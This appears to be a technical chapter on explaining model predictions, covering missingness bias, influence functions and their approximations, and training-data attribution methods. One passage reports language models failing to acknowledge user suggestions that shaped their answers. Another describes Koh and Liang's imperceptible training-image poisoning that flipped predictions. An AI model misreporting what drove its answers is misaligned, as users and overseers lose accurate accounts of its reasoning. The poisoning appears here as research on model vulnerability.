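Instead of removing a feature or training example, researchers often measure the effect of a tiny change, because this takes far less computation. Blacking out each pixel of a 100 × 100 image in turn requires running the model 10,000 times, whereas a single gradient calculation covers every pixel. The difference is much larger for training data, because each removal would require a new training run.

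This shortcut can fail for both methods because it is reliable only for small changes. A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, and an influence function describes how the trained model responds to small changes in the weights of the training points. Koh and Liang had this problem with a support vector machine, a type of classifier whose loss has a sharp bend. The second derivative didn't reflect how close a training point was to the bend, so the influence function considerably overestimated the effect of removing points. Replacing the bend with a smooth curve in the calculation fixed this.

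### What to put in place of a missing feature

A training algorithm can run as before when one record is deleted from the dataset, but most image classifiers cannot process an image with a region missing. Researchers have to fill the region with something, such as black pixels, a blur or random noise, and the model may then react to the filling.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, photographs with small squares blacked out. As they blacked out more squares, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels, including "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the image was black, most new predictions had little to do with the original picture. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first.

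This bias made LIME unreliable for ResNet-50. The researchers produced explanations with eight different filling colours, and their highest-ranked features agreed hardly more than random choices would. They also blacked out the squares that LIME ranked highest, which should change predictions faster than blacking out random squares, but for this network it made almost no difference.

Vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, process an image as a set of patches, so researchers can drop a patch instead of painting over it. When they did this, the predictions mostly stayed the same or changed to related labels, and LIME's explanations clearly outperformed random ones. Retraining ResNet-50 on partly blacked-out images also reduced the bias.

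Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how serious the bias can be in medicine. Their classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but predicted "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. They fitted a small linear correction to the classifier's outputs so that predictions for masked inputs better matched those for complete ones. This reduced the bias in medical images, text and tables, often as well as methods that need more computation. However, the resulting explanations describe the corrected model, not the original.

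The same problem occurs in tables of numbers, where it is harder to see. SHAP usually represents a missing feature by averaging the model's output over the values the feature takes in the data, and for simplicity it often treats the features as independent. The average can then include combinations that no real applicant has, such as a tiny income with enormous savings. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such unfamiliar combinations could distort Shapley-based scores for deep networks.

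### Keeping the model or changing it

Retraining can also remove a feature without filling in a substitute value. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method, Shapley regression values, that trains a separate model for every subset of the features. Retraining tests whether a model can do without the feature, while deleting the feature from a single input tests how the existing model uses it. If a hospital deletes the asthma entry from one patient's record, the model stays the same and the risk score rises. If it deletes the entry from every record and retrains, the new model may learn to recognise asthmatics by their medication and give the patient the same low score.

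Feature attribution normally keeps the model fixed, so it measures only the model that made the prediction. A removal effect compares that model with another trained without the removed data, so it also depends on the training procedure. Someone who receives a finished model without its training data can compute a saliency map but not a removal effect.

The two approaches also differ in how much computation they take. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations to explain one prediction with integrated gradients. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, needed about ten minutes on a graphics processor to estimate the influence of 10,000 training examples on one prediction. They had already shrunk the training set and kept two-thirds of the network's layers fixed to save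 time.

### Two models that recognised the same fish

Koh and Liang used influence functions to compare two classifiers that distinguished dogs from fish, both trained on 900 images of each animal. One was Inception, a neural network in which they retrained only the top layer. The other was a support vector machine that compared images pixel by pixel. They picked a photograph of a clownfish that both models labelled correctly.

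For the support vector machine, training images had more influence the closer their pixels were to those of the test photograph. Nearby fish mostly helped the correct prediction, and nearby dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and the two most helpful images shared distinctive features of clownfish. Some of the other most helpful images were of dogs. Training on a dog picture teaches the model that its features indicate a dog, which makes the model more likely to classify a photograph without those features as a fish.

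The comparison showed that two models can reach the same correct answer in different ways. But the researchers did not compute saliency maps for the photograph, so we don't know whether a feature method would also have revealed the difference. The detailed comparison also covers only one test image.

### Saliency and influence on the same sentences

Han and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on two tasks with 10,000 examples each. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and the other, natural language inference, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They explained 50 predictions for the first task and 30 for the second. They scored each word by multiplying its gradient by the numbers that represent the word in the model.

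They first checked the influence estimates by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 6.0% on average for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and barely changed it for inference.

The researchers then looked at training examples containing the word with the highest saliency score in the test input. These examples tended to have more influence than examples containing lower-scoring words for sentiment, but less for inference.

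In a second comparison, they deleted one word from the test input, recalculated the influence of every training example, and checked how many of the ten most influential examples remained in the top ten.

| Deleted word | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The word that most supported the prediction | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| A word with a middling score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| The word that most opposed the prediction | 75.6% | 33.0% |

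If the two methods agreed, deleting the word that most supports the prediction should change the list of influential training examples the most. This happened for sentiment analysis but not for natural language inference. Han and colleagues argue that single words matter less in inference because the answer depends on how the words in two sentences relate. They also argue that influence functions may suit such tasks better.

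The disagreement alone does not show which method is better. The researchers tested the influence estimates by retraining but ran no similar test of the saliency scores. The sentiment sentences came from the same collection as the training data, while the inference pairs came from HANS, an artificial dataset designed to expose models that rely on words shared by the two sentences in a pair. The model's unfamiliarity with sentences like those in HANS might explain part of the difference between the tasks.

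The influential examples, unlike highlighted words, could suggest that BERT was relying on shared words instead of understanding the passive voice. BERT correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training pairs with the most influence on this prediction were about unrelated subjects, but in all of them the two sentences shared many words, and one pair was the same sentence twice. Across the HANS pairs, high overlap was typical of the most influential examples, both supporting and opposing, and the pattern was about five times weaker for ordinary sentence pairs. Han and colleagues caution that a pattern in influential examples is not enough to conclude that the model used it.

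### Which part of which training example?

A person had to look through those sentence pairs to notice what they shared. Some methods automate part of this work by identifying which features of a training example gave it its influence. For the line through A, B and C, we can do this by slightly changing C's label and input, one at a time. The prediction at x = 2 rises by 0.429 for each unit added to C's label, and falls at a rate of 0.551 per unit as C's input increases.

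Koh and Liang derived a general formula for how training data affects a model's predictions, and used it on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data contained only four young children, three of whom had returned, and the model made many mistakes about other children. Using the formula, they found that these four records had by far the most influence on one of those mistakes, and that the entry marking each patient as a child was an important reason for that influence.

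Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, applied the idea to images. Their method first scores a training image by how similar its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is to that of the test image. It then calculates how a slight change to each pixel of the training image would change the score. The result is a heatmap on the training image that depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the method highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog.

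Their most revealing experiment used a training set of sheep and cows in which every sheep picture had a red square in the corner. The model learned to identify sheep by the square, so it often labelled sheep without one as cows. In a mislabelled test image, Grad-CAM, a common feature method, mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the square because the image did not contain one. The heatmap on the most influential training image did highlight the square. A counterfactual about the input could also have revealed the cause, since adding a red square to the test image would probably change the label to "sheep", but only someone who already suspected the square would think to try it.

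Bacha and George also checked their heatmaps on 1,000 pairs of training and test images. They kept the top 10% of pixels in each training image, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the model on the altered image for one step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels. This supports the heatmaps, but a single step is much less than full training, and replacing pixels with an average value again raises the problem of how to fill in missing pixels.

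### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard statistical analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran a huge number of tests without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining neural networks has similar problems. Saliency maps, for instance, can still look plausible after researchers replace a network's parameters with random numbers, which erases everything the network has learned.

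The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and checking that the real network gives a clearly different result. Twenty copies are enough for a basic statistical test. But this is a low bar, according to the paper, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. One reason is that a network may have several internal pathways that are each enough to produce an output (overdetermination).

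An exact removal effect always passes the randomisation test, because removing a training point cannot change the predictions of a network that was never trained, so every effect is zero. Estimates do not have this guarantee. For example, the gradient similarity that Bacha and George used ranks images even for a network with random parameters. They chose it partly because it had done well in earlier tests, including one that checked whether randomising the parameters changes the ranking.

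### Asking a language model what it relied on

Users of language models often supply information along with a question, such as a document or their own guess at the answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, studied whether models can report which of this information affected their answer. They measured the effect by removing the information, which is easy because a prompt without a document is still an ordinary prompt. When the model gave the answer that a piece of information supported, they counted the information as influential if the model gave that answer at most once in four attempts without it, and as non-influential if the model gave it at least three times.

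Eleven leading models did poorly when the information was a user's suggestion. Nine acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The researchers then trained four smaller models on their own answers, changing only the final statement about what the answer relied on so that it matched the removal test. For one of them, Qwen3-8B, average accuracy across influential and non-influential suggestions rose from 0.49, about the same as guessing, to 0.86. The training had not covered information in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, and accuracy there barely improved.

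Overdetermination affects this test too. If a document and the model's own knowledge could each produce the answer alone, the correct report under the test is that the answer did not rely on the document. The report also covers only the prompt. When a model correctly reports that it relied on none of the supplied information, its answer came from what it learned in training, but the user still doesn't know which training examples were responsible.

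## How the effect of removing a training point is calculated

Koh and Liang calculate the influence function from two gradients and the curvature of the training loss. Like Jaeckel, they start by slightly changing a point's weight instead of deleting the point.

### Deriving the formula

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on a point z when the parameters are θ. Training on n points minimises the average loss:

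R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

We write θ̂ ("theta hat") for the minimising parameters. If we give one training point z an extra weight ε (epsilon), training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Setting ε = 0 changes nothing, while setting ε = −1/n is equivalent to removing the point, because the extra term cancels its share of the average.

At the minimum of a smooth loss, the gradient is zero. If the extra weight moves the minimum from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, then

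∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. For a small ε the shift Δ is also small, so we can replace both gradients by straight-line approximations around θ̂. The first becomes ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ minimises R. The second gradient becomes ε∇L(z, θ̂) plus a term containing both ε and Δ. That term is a product of two small numbers, so we drop it. This leaves

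HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. In a model with one parameter, multiplying by H⁻¹ just means dividing by the second derivative. Per unit of extra weight, then, the parameters move by −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Setting ε = −1/n gives the change from removing the point:

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The last step is the chain rule. Let f be any quantity that depends on the parameters, such as a prediction or the loss on a test example. When the parameters move by Δ, f changes by about ∇f · Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. So

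removal effect on f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

For the line through the origin, θ is the slope. The loss on a point is ½(y − θx)², where the ½ only simplifies the derivatives. The gradient is −x(y − θx) and the second derivative is x². The second derivatives for A, B and C add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so H is 14/3 and (1/n)H⁻¹ is 1/14.

At the fitted slope of 1.643, the gradient for C is −3 × (6 − 4.929) = −3.214. Removing C should therefore change the slope by −3.214/14 = −0.230. The prediction at x = 2 is 2θ, so it should change by twice as much.

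| Point removed | Gradient | Estimated effect at x = 2 | Exact effect | Exact ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.643 | +0.092 | +0.099 | 1.08 |
| B | 2.571 | +0.367 | +0.514 | 1.40 |
| C | −3.214 | −0.459 | −1.286 | 2.80 |

The estimates have the right signs and rank the points correctly, but the estimate for C is barely a third of the true effect.

### Two gradients and a resistance

The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ̂), measures how strongly the point pulls on the parameters and in which direction. It is zero for a point that the model fits perfectly. This is correct for the line, because removing a point that lies on it doesn't change the fit. But a large neural network may fit nearly all of its training data closely, which leaves most points with tiny scores. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a weakness of the method and credits the criticism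 to Hammoudeh and Lowd.

The gradient of f measures how much the prediction, or the test loss, changes with each parameter. A training point that moves only parameters irrelevant to the test input has no effect on f.

Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first as along the second. If the gradient of a point's loss is equally large along both, removing the point moves the second parameter 100 times as far, because moving that parameter raises the loss on the remaining points much less. The formula therefore gives the most weight to directions in which the data hardly constrain the model.

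Koh and Liang tested whether the Hessian matters by leaving it out of the formula. In their classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s, the formula without the Hessian rated every training image of a 7 as helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 as harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images overlap positively, and without the Hessian, whether a training image counts as helpful or harmful depends only on whether its label matches the test image's. Only the full formula identified the 7s that harmed the prediction.

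### Four signs for one effect

Published definitions of influence differ in sign and scale. Suppose again that the correct answer at x = 2 is 4, so C is a helpful point. The table gives the estimated influence of C under four definitions, using half the squared error as the test loss.

| Definition | Value for C | A positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect on the prediction | −0.459 | removing the point raises the prediction |
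| Removal effect on the test loss | +0.328 | the point is helpful |
| Koh and Liang: effect of extra weight on the test loss | −0.984 | the point is harmful |
| Mucsányi and colleagues: the same with the sign flipped | +0.984 | the point is helpful |

Koh and Liang's score is the rate of change per unit of extra weight. We multiply it by −1/n, here −1/3, to get the removal effect. Mucsányi and colleagues flip the sign of Koh and Liang's score because readers expect a high score for a point that lowers the loss. Recent papers still differ. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) keeps Koh and Liang's sign, whereas *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite one and explains the difference in a footnote. We continue to use the removal effect, the value without the point minus the value with it. Anyone who compares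 scores from two papers or software packages should first test both on a point whose effect is obvious.

### Changing a point instead of removing it

The same derivation covers a training point with a different input or label. Instead of taking weight away from z, we move it from z to the altered point z′. The two gradients then enter with opposite signs:

change in parameters ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹[∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]

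The alteration does not have to be small. Koh and Liang point out that the weight can move gradually from one point to the other even when no intermediate point exists, as with two different words or labels. For a small change δ in a continuous input, such as the brightness of a pixel, the term in brackets is approximately the derivative of the gradient with respect to the input, multiplied by δ.

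If the label of C is 5 instead of 6, its gradient rises by 3, from −3.214 to −0.214. The formula gives a change of −3/14 in the slope and −0.429 in the prediction at x = 2, exactly as retraining does. The formula is less accurate if the input of C moves from 3 to 4 instead. It gives a change of −0.786 in the same prediction, but the true change is −0.524.

Koh and Liang used the version of the calculation for small changes to a training point to attack their Inception classifier of dogs and fish. For each test image, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a training image in the direction that would most increase the test loss, retraining after each adjustment. The changes were too small to see. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction. Engineers can use the same calculation to find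 out how vulnerable a model is to such attacks.

### Leverage

Changing the label of C to 3 has the same true effect as removing C, which is −1.286. The formula for changing the label gives this value exactly, while the formula for removal gives −0.459. The difference comes from the Hessian, H. A point's label does not affect the second derivative of its loss, so H stays the same when the label changes. Removing C reduces the summed Hessian from 14 to 5, but the removal formula still divides by 14.

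The derivation dropped exactly this when it discarded the term containing both ε and Δ. If we keep the term, the change in slope is the gradient divided by 14 − x² instead of 14, so

exact effect = estimate ÷ (1 − x²/14)

Statisticians call x²/14 the leverage of the point. It is 0.07 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.64 for C, which gives the ratios of 1.08, 1.40 and 2.80 in the first table. The estimate is worst for points with high leverage, where accuracy matters most because these points can move the fit the most.

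The error can also change how the points rank. If the label of A is 2 instead of 1, the formula estimates an effect of +0.408 for B and −0.367 for C. The exact effects are +0.571 and −1.029, so ranking by estimated size would put B above C even though C has the larger effect.

In linear regression, the leverages of all the points add up to the number of parameters, so with one parameter and 10,000 points the average leverage is 0.0001 and the correction hardly matters. When there are nearly as many parameters as points, the average is close to 1, and the usual formula can greatly underestimate the effect of removing almost any point. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found this pattern in logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs probabilities. On images, text and sound, the usual formula tended to underestimate the effect of removing data, and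 dividing each point's estimate by one minus its leverage brought the estimates close to the results of retraining.

For other models, keeping the dropped term gives one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a quadratic and jumps to its minimum. A single Newton step is exact for the line because its loss is already quadratic. For logistic regression on idealised random data, Rubinstein and Hopkins proved in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) that the Newton step is more accurate than the influence function whenever the number of parameters is much larger than the number of points removed. When one point is removed, their bounds imply that the influence function's typical error is larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of parameters. Researchers rarely use Newton steps on large models because every removal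 needs its own inverse Hessian, while the influence function uses the same one for every point.

### What deep networks do to the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, that it curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum, and that training has reached this minimum. Deep networks usually violate all three assumptions.

A neural network's loss has many minima, partly because swapping two units inside the network changes the parameters but not the predictions. The loss is often flat in some directions around a minimum. H then has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by the curvature, which is zero in those directions. Even when H has an inverse, the formula describes how the current minimum shifts, whereas a network retrained from scratch may end up at a different one. For example, if a network fits every training point exactly under squared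 error, every training gradient is zero, and the current parameters still minimise the loss after we remove any point. The formula correctly gives a shift of zero for this minimum, but that doesn't tell us where a new training run would end.

Engineers also often stop training early, to save computation or because the model does better on new data that way. ∇R(θ̂) is then not zero, so the derivation leaves out a term. Koh and Liang showed that, close to a minimum, the formula differs from a Newton step after reweighting the point only by an amount that is approximately the same for every training point, so it can still be used to compare points. In networks built from units that output zero for all negative inputs, the loss is not smooth and has bends like that of the support vector machine. Koh and Liang suggest smoothing these bends in the calculation too.

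The usual fix for flat directions is damping, which adds a small number λ (lambda) to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, a pull of 1 would move the parameters by 1,000 in that direction, far beyond the range where a straight-line approximation makes sense. With λ = 0.01, the shift is about 91. Damping can also turn a slightly negative curvature positive. But the result depends heavily on λ, which changes the shift elevenfold in this example, and there is no obvious way to choose it without retraining some models for comparison. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that too small a value makes the estimates much worse.

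Most current methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters near their current values. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that they do this because the matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that can be negative, so adding any positive λ guarantees an inverse.

These repairs make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. Deng and colleagues report a 2022 result by Juhan Bae and others that the repaired formula approximates the effect of removing the point while a penalty holds the network close to its current predictions, rather than the effect of retraining without the point. Experiments are needed to show whether the estimates still agree with retraining.

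### Avoiding the full Hessian

A network with a million parameters, tiny by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Inverting it takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, which no one can do for a large network. But the formula uses only the product of H⁻¹ and the gradient of f, a list s with one number per parameter. The estimate for each training point is then (1/n) s · ∇L(z, θ̂), so we need to compute s only once per test example. In the three-point example, dividing 2 by 14 gives 1/7, and multiplying each gradient in the first table by 1/7 gives the three estimates.

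We find s by solving Hs = ∇f. Koh and Liang used the fact that a computer can multiply H by any list of numbers v without constructing H. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, and computing it for a training point takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient.

Conjugate gradients is one method that uses only products of H with a vector. It finds s by minimising ½ s · Hs − s · ∇f, which is smallest when Hs = ∇f. Each step goes through the whole training set. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer often give a good approximation.

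Koh and Liang found that a second method, LiSSA, was much faster because each step uses only a random training point or a small batch. LiSSA applies the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … to matrices instead of numbers. For a = 0.5, ten terms give 1.998, close to the correct value of 2. For a = 0.01, a hundred terms give only 63 instead of 100. Small values of a correspond to directions of low curvature, so the series converges most slowly in the directions that carry the most weight in the formula. LiSSA can need thousands of steps for each test example. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that stopping early acts like extra damping, and they found that the low-curvature directions are essential for good estimates.

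### Approximations for large models

For language models, researchers usually replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix that they can invert directly. The most common choice is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It starts by ignoring interactions between the layers of the network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its share of the Hessian has a trillion entries. But the gradient for each weight is a product of two numbers, the input at one end of its connection and the gradient of the loss at the other end. If these two numbers vary more or less independently, two matrices of a million entries each are enough to approximate the trillion entries, an approximation called K-FAC.

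EK-FAC adds a correction by measuring the average squared gradient along each of the directions that the two matrices define, instead of inferring it from the matrices. To apply the inverse, the method rotates each layer's gradient into these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back (*Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, 2026).

Zhu and Cangelosi argue that for large models the error of EK-FAC is much smaller than that of LiSSA, but their analysis assumes that EK-FAC finds the right directions and is wrong only about the curvature along them. Wang and colleagues stress that more computation brings LiSSA closer to the correct answer but doesn't reduce the error of EK-FAC. They combine the two, using EK-FAC to rescale the problem so that LiSSA's iterations converge in hundreds of steps. On a convolutional image network, with scores averaged over several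 training runs, this raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.25 to 0.6. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reports experiments in which more accurate approximations of the curvature consistently gave better influence estimates. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix or slightly better, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC.

Finding the most influential points also requires a gradient for every training example, and each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues describe two shortcuts. Some researchers use only certain layers, and others calculate influence only for training texts that share words with the test text. Both shortcuts can miss influences, and the second is most likely to miss the abstract ones that are hardest to find by other means.

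Another approach is to compress each gradient and store it for later test examples. A projection records only the gradient's components along a limited number of directions, which may be random or based on the curvature. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, choose the directions using EK-FAC and keep only the sign of each component, plus one number per layer matrix for the overall size. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this shrinks a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes and takes a quarter of a second on one processor. At that rate, a million training examples would take about three days, and their compressed gradients would fit on an ordinary disk.

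Retraining models of this size took too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured how well their rankings agreed with those of uncompressed EK-FAC. This comparison shows that compression changes the rankings little, but it can't detect errors in EK-FAC itself. They did retrain GPT-2, which is much smaller, and found that the versions of the methods that agreed best with EK-FAC also tended to predict the results of retraining best.

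Some current methods also divide each gradient by its length. Sindlinger and colleagues do this so that a few training examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate every ranking. The scores then measure only whether two gradients point the same way, and no longer estimate how much a prediction would change.

### Methods without a Hessian

TracIn, a method from 2020, estimates a training point's effect from the steps taken during training. Each step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on the current batch, by an amount that depends on a number called the learning rate. A step on point z therefore lowers the test loss by approximately the learning rate times ∇f · ∇L(z, θ), where f is the test loss. TracIn adds up these amounts over all the steps that used z. As Mucsányi and colleagues point out, TracIn resembles integrated gradients, because the contributions of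 all the training points add up to approximately the total fall in the test loss. In practice, researchers compute the gradients only at a few saved stages of training.

TracIn does not estimate the effect of removing a training point. Suppose training adjusts the line one point at a time and has reached the least-squares slope. With a learning rate of 0.02, a step on C raises the prediction at x = 2 by 0.129, and steps on A and B together lower it by about as much. Every further pass adds to TracIn's total for C, even though the line ends each pass roughly where it began and the effect of removing C stays the same.

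The time saved can be large. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce a comparison of several methods for finding mislabelled digits in MNIST. LiSSA took 4,900 seconds, TracIn with ten saved stages took 42, and a projection onto 100 random directions took 1.9. All three found the wrong labels about equally well, scoring between 98.6 and 99.7 out of 100. The success of random directions suggests that finding wrong labels is much easier than estimating the effect of removing a training point, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a method estimates those effects accurately.

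Other researchers compare the training and test gradients of the finished model directly, which is equivalent to replacing H with the identity matrix. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses this method to study how harmful training examples affect a language model, and measures only the angle between the gradients. This takes little compute, but it leaves out the resistance of the other data, the part of the formula that allowed Koh and Liang to identify the harmful 7s.

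Representer points, which Hammoudeh and Lowd also count among the gradient-based methods, apply to networks trained with a penalty on large weights in the last layer. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss with respect to these weights exactly cancels the gradient of the penalty. The weights are then a sum with one term for each training point, and so is the model's score for any test input. Each term in the score is proportional to the gradient of the point's loss with respect to the model's output, multiplied by the similarity between the training and test inputs as the earlier layers represent them. The calculation needs no second derivatives, and the terms add up to the whole score, which removal effects generally do not. But a point's term is not the amount the score would lose if the point were removed, because retraining without it would also change the other points'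 terms. The method also treats the earlier layers as fixed, although they were trained on the same points.

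## Different meanings of removing a training point

Removing C from the three-point dataset has one exact effect on the prediction at x = 2, because training on the same points always gives the line the same slope. For a neural network, the effect of removing an image depends on the seed, the other images in the dataset, and whether the engineer trains a new network or continues training the old one. A question about the effect of removing a point therefore needs to specify what stays the same.

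Researchers who divide credit among training points usually subtract the prediction without a point from the prediction with it, which reverses the sign of the removal effect. Under this convention, the leave-one-out credit at x = 2 is +1.29 for C, −0.10 for A and −0.51 for B.

### The same training run without one point

The narrowest version keeps everything fixed except the point. Write f(D, s) for the prediction of the model that results from training on dataset D with seed s. For a training point z,

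removal effect = f(D without z, s) − f(D, s)

This definition suits questions about the history of a particular model, such as why a bank's model refused a certain loan. The effect can depend on when training used the point. Suppose training starts from a slope of 0 and takes one step on each point, with a learning rate of 0.1. If C comes last, leaving it out changes the prediction at x = 2 by −2.77. If C comes first, the change is only −1.94, because the later steps on A and B partly undo the step on C.

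Reusing the seed does not keep the batches the same, because leaving out one example z shifts later examples between batches. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) reports that this shift can give the network very different final parameters. An engineer can avoid the shift by leaving every batch as it was and multiplying the gradient of z by zero.

Unrolled differentiation estimates the effect of doing this without a second training run. It tracks a list of numbers r, the rate at which the parameters would change if z had slightly less weight throughout training. r starts at zero, and each training step updates it:

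new r = (I − ηH) r + η∇L(z, θ)

Here η (eta) is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The first term carries the existing shift forward, shrinking it in directions where the loss curves upwards. The second term applies only to steps that use z. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues note that the method works even if training stops before reaching a minimum, and that it accounts for the order of the batches.

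Influence functions use only the final parameters, so they are unsuitable for estimating the effect of removing a point at a particular stage of training, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) concludes. This limitation matters for models trained on one dataset and then on another, since the formula treats the two as a single dataset. But unrolled differentiation takes far more computation, because it needs second derivatives at every step.

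### The range of models that training could produce

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that chance should be part of the definition, and ask how removing a point changes the whole distribution of outcomes over seeds. They define distributional influence as any measure of the difference between the distributions with and without the point. Examples are the change in the mean prediction, the change in the variance of the predictions, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

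We can make the line depend on the random seed by stopping training early. Suppose the seed sets the starting slope to 0 or 2, and training runs for three steps on the whole dataset with a learning rate of 0.05.

| Prediction at x = 2 | Start at 0 | Start at 2 | Mean | Gap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With C | 3.20 | 3.31 | 3.25 | 0.11 |
| Without C | 1.16 | 2.84 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| Removal effect | −2.04 | −0.46 | −1.25 | |

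With one seed, the effect of removing C is more than four times as large as with the other. Removing C also makes the outcome much less predictable, because the loss on A and B alone curves less sharply, so training moves the slope towards the minimum more slowly. The mean outcome alone doesn't show this drop in predictability.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the mean prediction at a test input more than removing any other. Removing a second point shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs. This second point was the most influential by Wasserstein distance, and someone who wants a model to behave consistently each time it is retrained would care about it more.

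Averaging over seeds also helped in a practical test. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried to make an image classifier more accurate by removing 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. They used influence functions to choose the images, either separately for each seed, retraining with that same seed, or by picking the images that looked most harmful on average across ten seeds. Both methods improved accuracy, but averaging improved it more, even though each separate choice was tailored to the model it was meant to improve.

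The distributional view also suggests why earlier researchers often found almost no correlation between influence estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same when they compared individual training runs, but when they averaged over many seeds, the predicted and actual means correlated very well. They conclude that the earlier comparisons used too few runs to detect the effect of a single point.

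### What influence functions estimate when training is random

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive the influence function without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. They prove that, under certain conditions, the shift r from unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function's estimate as training continues, regardless of where training ends up.

In the line example, once the slope has settled at 1.643, each further step on the whole dataset with a learning rate of 0.05 multiplies r by 0.3 and adds −0.161, the learning rate times the gradient for C. r starts at zero and becomes −0.161, −0.209, then −0.223, approaching −0.230, which is the influence function's estimate of how much removing C changes the slope.

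For a neural network, each seed produces different final parameters, and the formula gives a shift for each set. According to the theorem, training many networks on the full data and shifting each by its own estimate gives approximately the range of networks that training without the point would have produced. The formula does not predict which of those networks a particular seed would produce. This may be why influence functions can predict single retraining runs poorly and still be useful on average.

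The theorem requires that the learning rate shrink towards zero in a suitable way, that training converge fast enough to a minimum, and that removing the point not pull the parameters along directions in which the loss is flat. These conditions are weaker than requiring a single minimum, but engineers often stop training before the conditions hold. In a test on a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 90% late in training.

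The theorem also leaves the error from leverage untouched, because both methods extend the effect of a slight reduction in weight to full removal.

### Removing a point from random parts of the data

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, wanted to know which training labels a network learns only by memorising them. They defined the memorisation score of a training example as

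P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it)

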